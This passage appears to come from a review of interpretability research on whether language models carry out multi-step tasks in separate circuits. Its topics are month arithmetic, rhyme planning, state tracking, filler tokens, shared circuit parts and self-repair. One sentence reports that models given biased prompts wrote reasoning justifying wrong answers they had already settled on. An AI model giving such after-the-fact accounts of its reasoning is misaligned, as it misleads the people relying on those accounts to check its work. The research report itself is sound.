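Much of the disagreement disappears when the heuristics are described in terms of the dials and the line. A neuron that responds most to even results reads the period-2 dial, and one that responds most to results ending in 5 reads the period-10 dial. A range rule corresponds to an arc of the period-100 dial or a stretch of the line. Baeumel and colleagues similarly propose that heuristics are fragments of the digit circuits. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

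*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the descriptions are compatible. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could move six places around that circle.

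Feucht and colleagues searched for directions in the residual stream along which patching would change only the starting month, only the number of months to add, or only the answer. At the last token, they could swap either input with more than 95 per cent success immediately before the MLP in layer 18. Immediately after it, success at swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. They then copied the sum from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they instead copied from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. They had not trained the directions for transfers between tasks, so the result is unlikely to be a by-product of the search.

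This is unusually clear evidence for separate steps, and the model's errors add to it. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its activations into a plain sum revealed the correct total (here, 30) in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month.

The addition step, however, is itself divided into parts. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A small network in *Assign and Add* (2026), trained on sums that involve variables, similarly has a single addition circuit that contains periodic neurons.

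There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and 28 neurons shared among several periods cannot hold a lookup entry for each. If those neurons do most of the computation, something closer to rotation is more plausible. But when Feucht and colleagues changed the periodic representations directly to alter an answer, they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The balance could also differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number representations appear in every kind of language model it examined, but that models with similar-looking representations can differ fundamentally in how usable the structure is.

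Ablation could show whether the neurons are table entries or read dials. An experimenter could find the neurons that contribute most to the last digit of sums like 36 + 59, ablate them, and test all 100 pairs of last digits. The errors should be confined to 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 if the neurons are table entries, but should spread smoothly to nearby pairs such as 7 + 8 if they read dials. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations come closest to this test, but a rule like "the first number is even" is too broad to separate the two accounts, because a table and a period-2 dial would both produce it.

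## Computation spread across token positions

The hypothesis orders steps by layer, but a transformer also spreads computation across tokens. Attention in a higher layer can use what lower layers computed at any earlier token. During generation, the model keeps every token's keys and values in the KV cache, so a result computed at one token stays available many tokens later. A step can therefore start at one token and finish at another, or store its result at several tokens.

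### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the original line several words before the rhyme (recounted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026).

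In a test on 25 poems, injecting the features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also intervened at each position in the carrot prompt, and only the intervention at the line break worked. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The J-lens swap mentioned earlier, which changed a planned rhyme in Claude, also suggests planning and does not depend on a transcoder.

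A planned rhyme is an intermediate result, much like Texas in the Dallas question. One computation selects the word, and others use it to build the line. Unlike Texas, the rhyme eventually appears in the output. But a model can also rhyme without a plan, by writing most of the line, then attending to the last word of the first line and picking a word that rhymes with it.

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) tested where open models keep information about the rhyme. They wrote pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched activations from one version into the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the last word of the version the activations came from. The table shows the results of patching all layers at once.

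| Model | Patched at last word | Patched at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3 27B used it there. Decoding alone would again have wrongly suggested that the other models used it too. The successful patching at the last word is also weak evidence of planning, because replacing the activations at "fright" with those for "fear" in every layer is close to changing the word in the prompt.

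In Gemma-3 27B, patching a single layer at the last word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, while replacing the whole activation at the best layer changed it in 63 per cent. No head had a measurable effect alone. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are imprecise, but patching random sets of heads never changed the rhyme.

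Maar and colleagues studied a different model, Gemma2 9B, to find the parts that use the plan. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they added a direction for words ending in "-ain" at the line break, the second line ended with "sun and rain" instead. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on the next word in the four couplets they analysed. These heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the output only at certain points, usually near the end, where MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the rhyme into particular words.

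It is less clear how often open models prepare for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues compared lines that models wrote normally with lines written while the models were steered toward a new rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the earlier words in the second line had made the rhyme more likely. All 23 models tested showed signs of this preparation, though it was weaker in small ones.

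Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little evidence that Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters prepare for a rhyme in the words leading up to it. In their attribution graphs, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve a sound such as "-ayed". Steering the features for these sounds produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models. But the words the models wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen missed many of the sound features, so their steering may have changed the plan less completely than Maar and colleagues' did.

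Small models seem not to store a plan for the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with the activation from another poem produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Steering rhyme features at the line break usually made the model begin the line with the injected word, without changing the rhyme.

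Models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found accountant features that were active at "is" and fed other features that promote "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the planned word's features by five made "an" much more likely. This effect mostly disappeared when they froze the model's other features. The model therefore seems to infer the noun from the description and then the article from the noun, all within a single token position.

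These findings are consistent with separate circuits for separate steps. In Gemma, some attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break and others read it from there, although the evidence for the two steps comes from different models. Steps can be further apart than the Dallas example suggests, because the later step gets the earlier result by attending to a previous token, and that result can go unused for most of a line. Models that only attend back to the last word do little that could be called planning, since the result they pass on is the sound of a word in the prompt.

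### Tracking a state through many updates

Following a game or a program requires a model to update a state repeatedly, whereas writing a couplet requires it to hold one choice. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies this repeated updating with permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects. The permutation 42315 moves the first object to fourth place, keeps the second where it is, and so on, turning ABCDE into DBCAE.

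Suppose a model reads the permutations 42315, 12534, 21345 and 12354 and has to give the final order of five items. It could apply the permutations one at a time, or it could combine neighbouring ones without first computing the order they act on, since 42315 followed by 12534 always has the same effect as 32514.

| | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | DBCAE | 32514 and 21354 |
| Round 2 | DBAEC | 31425, so BDACE |
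| Round 3 | BDAEC | |
| Round 4 | BDACE | |

If h(t, l) is what the model holds at permutation t after layer l, the paired method computes

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

where the dot means doing the first permutation and then the second. Each layer doubles the number of permutations that an entry covers, as in the joining of links described earlier. A hundred permutations then need about seven layers instead of about a hundred.

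Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to predict the objects' order after each permutation. To trace the information, they changed the first permutation, then restored the original activations at a chosen layer for all tokens up to a chosen point. If the model combined neighbouring permutations, restoring a short stretch should recover the original answer in low layers, but each higher layer should need a stretch about twice as long. They found this pattern, and probes at higher layers could read the correct order for exponentially longer sequences. They found no evidence that any model applied the permutations one at a time.

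Some models combined the method with a shortcut based on parity. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Parity does not depend on the order of the swaps, so a model can work it out for the whole sequence at once. This rules out half of the possible final orders, and the model finds the rest of the answer by combining neighbours. Only the models that used parity had attention heads in early layers that picked out the odd permutations.

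GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were first pretrained on language. Pretrained Pythia models usually used the plain method, while those trained from random weights usually used the parity method. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned, but the order of the training examples could change it. Models using the plain method generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues caution that their tests rule out some algorithms but don't prove that a model follows the remaining one.

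As with joined links, the intermediate results differ from those a person would write down. In the example, the final answer does not depend on BDAEC, the order after the third permutation. The steps of the problem therefore do not each have their own circuit, but this is still consistent with the idea that circuits run in order and communicate through the residual stream.

Ordinary pretrained models may not build up a state at all. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box asked about. Probes for each object's location across all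 the boxes stayed below 30 per cent. If the model applied the instructions in turn, the box's earlier contents should become readable at lower layers than its final contents, but they did not.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel after identifying which box the question is about. For "put" instructions, it uses attention heads that pass along the object's position in the text, much like the pointers in the stories about Bob and Carla. For "remove" instructions, it marks the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. Erasing this mark made the object reappear in the model's answer.

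A failed probe is weak evidence, but this explanation also predicts specific mistakes. If a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama left it out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the hat in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 per cent of Llama's.

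The hypothesis fails more seriously here because the model seems to have no intermediate state to pass from one update to the next. It has separate mechanisms for "put" and "remove", but they work in parallel. When an object was removed and later put back, CodeLlama wrongly left it out 62 per cent of the time. Llama, the larger model, did so only 1 per cent of the time, so it must take some account of the order of instructions.

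### Computing over meaningless tokens

Filler text adds token positions without adding information. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer, and looked at what two large open models computed at those positions. One task asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another gave equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21" and asked for 3da − 79, which requires four steps: 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 = 243 and 243 − 79 = 164.

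| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| A letter in the name of a recalled place or element | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the extra positions need information from the question to do useful computation.

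Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to each position in the upper half of the layers to find out what the positions held. They subtracted each word's average score across examples, which removes words that appear whatever the question, and added up the remaining scores to get a list of 50 candidate tokens for each question. When the models correctly answered sums of two facts, the two facts were the top two numbers in 35 per cent of DeepSeek's lists and 74 per cent of Kimi's.

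Another language model, acting as a judge and given the lists but not the questions, identified both facts in 82 and 90 per cent of cases. Some of this improvement came from clues such as the names of elements. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two facts in the list with random numbers, the judge still identified them in 39 per cent of the DeepSeek cases and 28 per cent of the Kimi ones. The rates without a judge therefore better indicate how directly the model represents the numbers. On the equations, where names offered no clues, the lens found the middle value (81 in the example) in 82 per cent of DeepSeek's lists, and using the judge barely raised that rate.

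The facts appeared in a consistent order. In DeepSeek, the first fact was clearest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, immediately before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

To test causation, the researchers took two questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the KV cache for the filler tokens from one run into the other. With a hundred filler dots, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions. The model gave that answer in only 13 per cent of cases, perhaps because the final position could still read the original question. On the equations, a similar intervention raised the answer implied by the new middle value from rank 236 to rank 15.

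In a finer version of the test, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the order of the facts along the dots mattered, using pairs of sums that differed only in the first fact. Copying all the filler moved the other sum's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable moved it up 65, while copying the other 41 moved it up 12. The model therefore mainly used the fact from the positions where the lens had found it.

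These results help explain why filler improved the scores in Greenblatt's tests even though it adds no layers. With filler, the two facts don't have to share one position, so the model can work on them in parallel. On the equations, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as without filler, but across many positions. Filler computation fits the hypothesis well if it links steps to positions as well as layers, though the transplants do not show which parts of the model carry out each step.

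### What written reasoning leaves inside the model

When DeepSeek wrote out its working on the same equations, each value instead became readable just before the position where the model wrote it. The model still had to compute 102 from 51 internally, but it could then read 102 from the text, as Claude presumably did when it wrote out its working with its J-space removed.

When a model writes out its steps, attention heads have to bring each written result back into the computation, so the link between two steps includes both the visible token and the heads that retrieve it. Pan and colleagues report that Cabannes and colleagues (2024) identified "iteration heads", which attend to the model's own earlier output. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5". Dutta and colleagues (2024) found heads that moved information in the early layers of Llama 2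 as it worked through multi-step questions about an ontology, a set of categories and their relations.

Not every written step is a link of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Maar and colleagues, used prompts that biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In such cases the model probably settled on an answer before writing the steps, much as Claude chose "rabbit" before writing the line. Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the written steps that influence later reasoning and the final answer. A step without such influence may be part of the written explanation but play no role in computing the answer.

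The computation behind one written step can extend over many tokens. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided solutions to maths problems into spans and labelled each with one of eight operations, including recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. They then tested whether probes could identify each span's operation from the activations of three Qwen and Gemma models. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers.

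Much of this information can be predicted from the wording of a span. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the words scored 0.849 and the probe scored 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that spans of the right kind always rank above the others. The probe therefore finds a modest amount of information beyond the wording. The labels are uncertain, because GPT-5 assigned them and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 spans.

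In the lowest layers, the signal was concentrated on a few tokens in each span. By the middle layers it was spread more evenly, and the same word had different representations in different operations. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the coming operation weakened. The model therefore forms this representation from the preceding text as well as the words of the new step.

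This spreading is consistent with the hypothesis, because a circuit for arithmetic could be active at every token of a calculation and affect the activations at all of them. But separable activations do not show that such a circuit exists, because the same components could produce different activations for deduction and arithmetic. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether changing the representation of an operation changes what the model does next. Their probes also identify the kind of step but not its result, so they do not show what one step passes to another.

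## Whether each function has its own parts

If a set of parts forms a module for a function, those parts should perform it in every task that requires it, and the function should fail without them. Operations that use the same result, such as Claude's direction for "France", do not necessarily share a module, because different heads and neurons could carry out each operation.

### Circuits that share parts

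Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for reused parts in tasks where one contains another. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. The "repeat" operation copies a string twice, and "echo" copies it once and then writes the last symbol again.

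For each operation, the researchers trained a mask that kept as few activations as possible and set the rest to their average values, while preserving the model's output. The copy circuit was the smallest, with 13.3 per cent of the activations. The circuit for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings first, was the largest, with 39 per cent.

They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of activations in both divided by the number in either. For most pairs it was between 0.20 and 0.30. If two unrelated circuits contain fractions p and q of a model's activations, the overlap expected by chance is

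pq / (p + q − pq)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.09 for circuits the size of those for copying and repeating (13.3 and 19.9 per cent), so an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30 would be two or three times chance. For two circuits as large as the one for prepend, the overlap expected by chance is 0.24.

Even this baseline may be too low, because unrelated circuits can be concentrated in the same region of a network. In the half of the model that writes the output, the copy circuit kept many of the activations that fetch the input string but almost none in the MLPs. If two circuits each used a random 40 per cent of the same third of a network, each would contain 13.3 per cent of the network's activations, and their overlap would be 0.25.

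Running one operation's circuit on another operation is more informative. The repeat circuit copied 90 per cent of strings correctly and the echo circuit 83 per cent, as expected if both contain the parts needed for copying. But the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting performed poorly on each other's operations, even though they shared many parts, with overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42. The swap circuit reversed 27 per cent of strings correctly, and the reverse circuit swapped only 1 per cent.

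Combining circuits gave mixed results. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo a string alone, but together they echoed 78 per cent correctly. The echo circuit scored 93 per cent alone but only 6 per cent when combined with the reverse circuit. One possible reason is that the activations outside the combined circuit were fixed at their averages for reversing, which may have acted as an instruction to reverse. The same problem affects circuits tested alone. The copy circuit kept copying when the instruction was to swap, which Mondorf and colleagues read as a sign that it performs only its own function. But the activations outside it were fixed at their averages for copying examples, which could also have caused it to keep copying.

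In pretrained language models, some attention heads serve many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives induction heads as an example and contrasts them with specialised parts, such as neurons that detect French. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for several tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all of them. Three were attention heads. One of these mostly attended to the start-of-text token, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The other 14 components were whole MLP blocks. These are weak evidence of a shared function, because a block would appear in the circuits for two tasks even if each task used different neurons in it.

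In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such incidental overlap. They studied three skills in GPT-2 small that build on each other: reading the previous token, induction, and learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. A circuit found from ordinary text also includes components for whatever else the text requires, so they made two altered versions of each text. One captured the effects of other skills, and the other captured what the model would predict from the last token alone. They kept only the chains of components that appeared in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuit for either altered version.

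The table compares the overlap of ordinary circuits with that of these "skill paths", using five circuit discovery methods. One of its tasks, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, should need the previous-token skill but not induction.

| Pair | Ordinary circuits | Skill paths |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous token | 5–19% | 67–79% |
| Learning from examples and induction | 15–18% | 59–71% |
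| Later year and previous token | 8–18% | 67–77% |
| Later year and induction | 5–15% | 4–17% |

The graph has about 45,000 possible connections and each skill has only a few hundred paths, so chance overlap should be a few per cent. The last row is a better control because it shows that the method does not raise the overlap of every pair. However, the paper defines overlap as the share of the more complex skill's connections that also belong to the simpler one. To show that induction contains the previous-token skill, one would need the share of the previous-token skill's connections that also belong to induction.

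The removal test is less convincing. Removing the paths for a skill cut accuracy to between 0 and 8 per cent, whereas removing 500 random paths left it at 18 to 30 per cent. But removing any skill's paths ruined performance on all the skills, including the simpler ones. This is partly expected, since the skills are nested. One could test for selective damage by removing the induction paths and checking whether the model can still choose a later year.

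### How a needed part can look unimportant

The Hydra effect is an example of self-repair, in which later parts make up for some of what an ablated part contributed. Self-repair can make a module look dispensable. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit of "Austin", a later head B adds 0.3, and a neuron N responds to A's output by subtracting 0.8. If A is ablated, B adds 1.2 instead and N subtracts nothing, so the combined contribution falls only from 1.5 to 1.2.

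| Contribution to "Austin" | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron N | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A contributes far more than anything else, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.3. Removing B alone also causes a drop of 0.3, so neither head looks important by itself, yet removing both causes a drop of 1.5. When A is removed, B takes over A's function, so the model has a spare copy of it, while N compensates only by no longer suppressing the answer.

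*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated part's direct contribution. Here that is −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7, with 0.9 coming from B and 0.8 from N.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in their 2023 study of the Hydra effect, which covered 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated attention in the lower layers of their 32-layer model, most of the response came from later attention layers. When they ablated attention at layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the score of the most likely word and now lowered it less. At that layer, the size of the lost contribution explained 92 per cent of the variance in the size of the response.

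Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the lost head. They estimate that perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair comes from normalisation. Before scoring the next token, a model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else is slightly larger after the division. If "Austin" has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and everything else grows by 2 per cent, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has taken over the head's function.

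The researchers traced some of the remaining compensation to small sets of neurons like N. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's contribution. These neurons differed between prompts, so listing a model's compensating neurons once is not enough to control for them.

The best-documented backup components are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads raise their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each separately. When the researchers removed the name movers and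 held the backups at their original outputs, Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair on this task to two "negative" heads, which normally work against the answer but do so less during the repair. The backup heads may also have a role when nothing has been removed, since Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in ordinary text. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a task needs doing, and that the earliest one usually does the task and removes the signal.

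The most recent account goes further. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of an opposing influence that was already present in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' signal from its normal strength (λ = 1), through a neutral value (λ = 0), to the signal for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). For each of 81 later neurons or directions, they fitted the line

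contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The slope was negative for 52 of them, so these supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. If a part switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

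This is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't rule out spare copies. If head B's contribution in the example rose steadily from 0.3 to 1.2 as A's output faded, B would also have a negative slope, but it would still be performing A's function. The researchers chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words connected with truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

These two kinds of repair have different consequences for the hypothesis. If a spare copy takes over, the step has more parts than its apparent circuit, whereas if opposition is reduced, the step may have only one circuit, and a single ablation makes it look less important than it is. Experimenters can distinguish the two by ablating parts in groups or by holding later parts at their original outputs. Finding the right group is still difficult. Across several behaviours in GPT-2 small, the scores from *Conditional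 Co-Ablation* had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head contributed.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Another problem with circuit discovery is that several sets of parts may explain a behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues looked for this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using MLPs small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The MLPs computed Boolean functions, which combine true and false inputs, and an explanation had to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one network could have several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under causal tests.

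Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, "exactly one of a and b is true" can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two give the same output for every input, so only their intermediate results can distinguish them.

Faithfulness has a similar weakness. Suppose seven parts of a model contribute +4, +2, +3, +3, −1, −2 and −3 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 6. The +4 and +2 parts alone produce a lead of 6, and the other five produce 0. The two +3 parts alone also produce 6, and the other five again produce 0. By the formulas given earlier, each pair is a circuit with perfect scores of 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Both circuits are small and they share no parts, although the intact model uses all seven.

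A real model has far more parts, so many more combinations come close to the right total. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, prove that transformers have several faithful circuits with little overlap, assuming that the contributions of different connections roughly add up. They also searched for such circuits in GPT-2, using a method that penalised any connection it had already used. A circuit had to solve the task with every other connection set to zero, use few connections, and leave the rest of the model unable to solve it. For the Mary and John task they found these two:

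| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two unrelated circuits of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9 per cent. The overlap is about twice what chance would produce, even though the search discouraged it, but it is still very small.

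After Chen, Jin and colleagues removed A, the model still had 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, but its accuracy was no better than guessing. This counts against their interpretation that the intact model has several working mechanisms for the task, because a second one should have let the model keep doing it. Either the 96 connections that A and B share are essential, or B works only when most of the model is switched off.

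Another result supports the same conclusion. Across 20 circuits, 11 connections appeared every time, whereas 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Three connections alone scored 86.7 per cent. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. That head is one of the two negative heads in *Copy Suppression*, which work against the answer. It can probably produce the answer here because the sentence contains "John" twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers the score of each name it reads, it lowers John's more, leaving Mary with the higher score. The three connections would then pass the test by doing something different from what the intact model does.

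The choice of test also affects how many circuits pass, and a stricter test excludes many alternatives, though not all. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another discovery method from different random starting points. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when a circuit only had to predict the right name, and by 34 per cent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every word.

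Finding the same circuit repeatedly does not show that it is the only one. In the string-editing model, five searches for the prepend circuit gave exactly the same result, but searches that replaced activations with zeros instead of with their averages found different circuits for the same operations.

Such differences do not always matter. The Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* were interchangeable, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven reasonable choices of method, were not. A faithful circuit for getting from Dallas to Texas would therefore show that its parts can carry out that step under the test conditions. Researchers would also need to intervene in the intact model to show that it normally uses those parts.

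### Whether attention design concentrates a function

A model's architecture may affect how easy its functions are to locate. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values among several query heads. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Those seven can attend to different tokens, but they all copy from the same values.

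Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The table shows how many ablations this took. The last column covers only facts that every model in the same family knew.

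| Model | Mary and John | Induction | Facts each model knew | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | none found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Model size does not explain these large differences. Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer ablations for induction than the much smaller Pythia-1.4B. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. The number of ablations Qwen2.5-0.5B needed for facts is in some doubt, because the paper gives eight in its text and one in its table.

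Part of the difference may come from how much each ablation removes. Seven query heads share each set of values in Qwen2.5-7B, so zeroing one set affects all seven, while in Pythia it affects only one head. Counting ablations would then make the Qwen circuits look smaller than they are. The experiment also ablated only attention heads, so it cannot show whether the knowledge in the MLPs is concentrated.

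The six models come from only two families, which differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as in attention design. The prompts for facts also differed, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with each design. Pythia's results also depend heavily on the facts chosen, since the largest Pythia model needed 4 ablations for one set and 93 for the other.

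A concentrated circuit is not necessarily a module either. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was in the bottom layer for both the names task and factual recall. Every later layer depends on the bottom layer's output, so removing that head might damage almost any ability. Venkatesh showed that ablating random heads in the middle layers did not harm performance on the names task, so the bottom-layer head is unusually important. Showing that it belongs to one function would also require finding tasks that the model can still do without it.

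## Whether the verdict depends on the units of analysis

Researchers have described step circuits in attention heads, neurons and learned features, and a computation that looks concentrated in one of these units can look spread out in another. Suppose part of an activation carries two signals, s for the state and c for the request for a capital, but the two neurons that carry them hold mixtures:

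u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2

If s is 3 and c is 1, then u is about 2.8 and v about 1.4. Ablating neuron u changes s to 1 and c to −1, which damages both steps. Removing the direction for s changes s to 0 and leaves c at 1. The network therefore fails the test of selective damage when the experimenter ablates neurons but passes it when they ablate directions.

Looking for better units seems worthwhile, but too much freedom in choosing them can make steps look separate when they are not. An experimenter free to use any units could define one for each question, and each would look perfectly specific to its question. Units that separate the steps are good evidence of separate computation only if there are few of them, they work on new prompts, and altering them has the effects on the model expected from their labels.

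### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph of the Dallas question describes Claude using a transcoder's features, and the graph's error nodes contain whatever those features miss. Learned features can miss a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage could be worse when studying a circuit, which requires using features at several layers.

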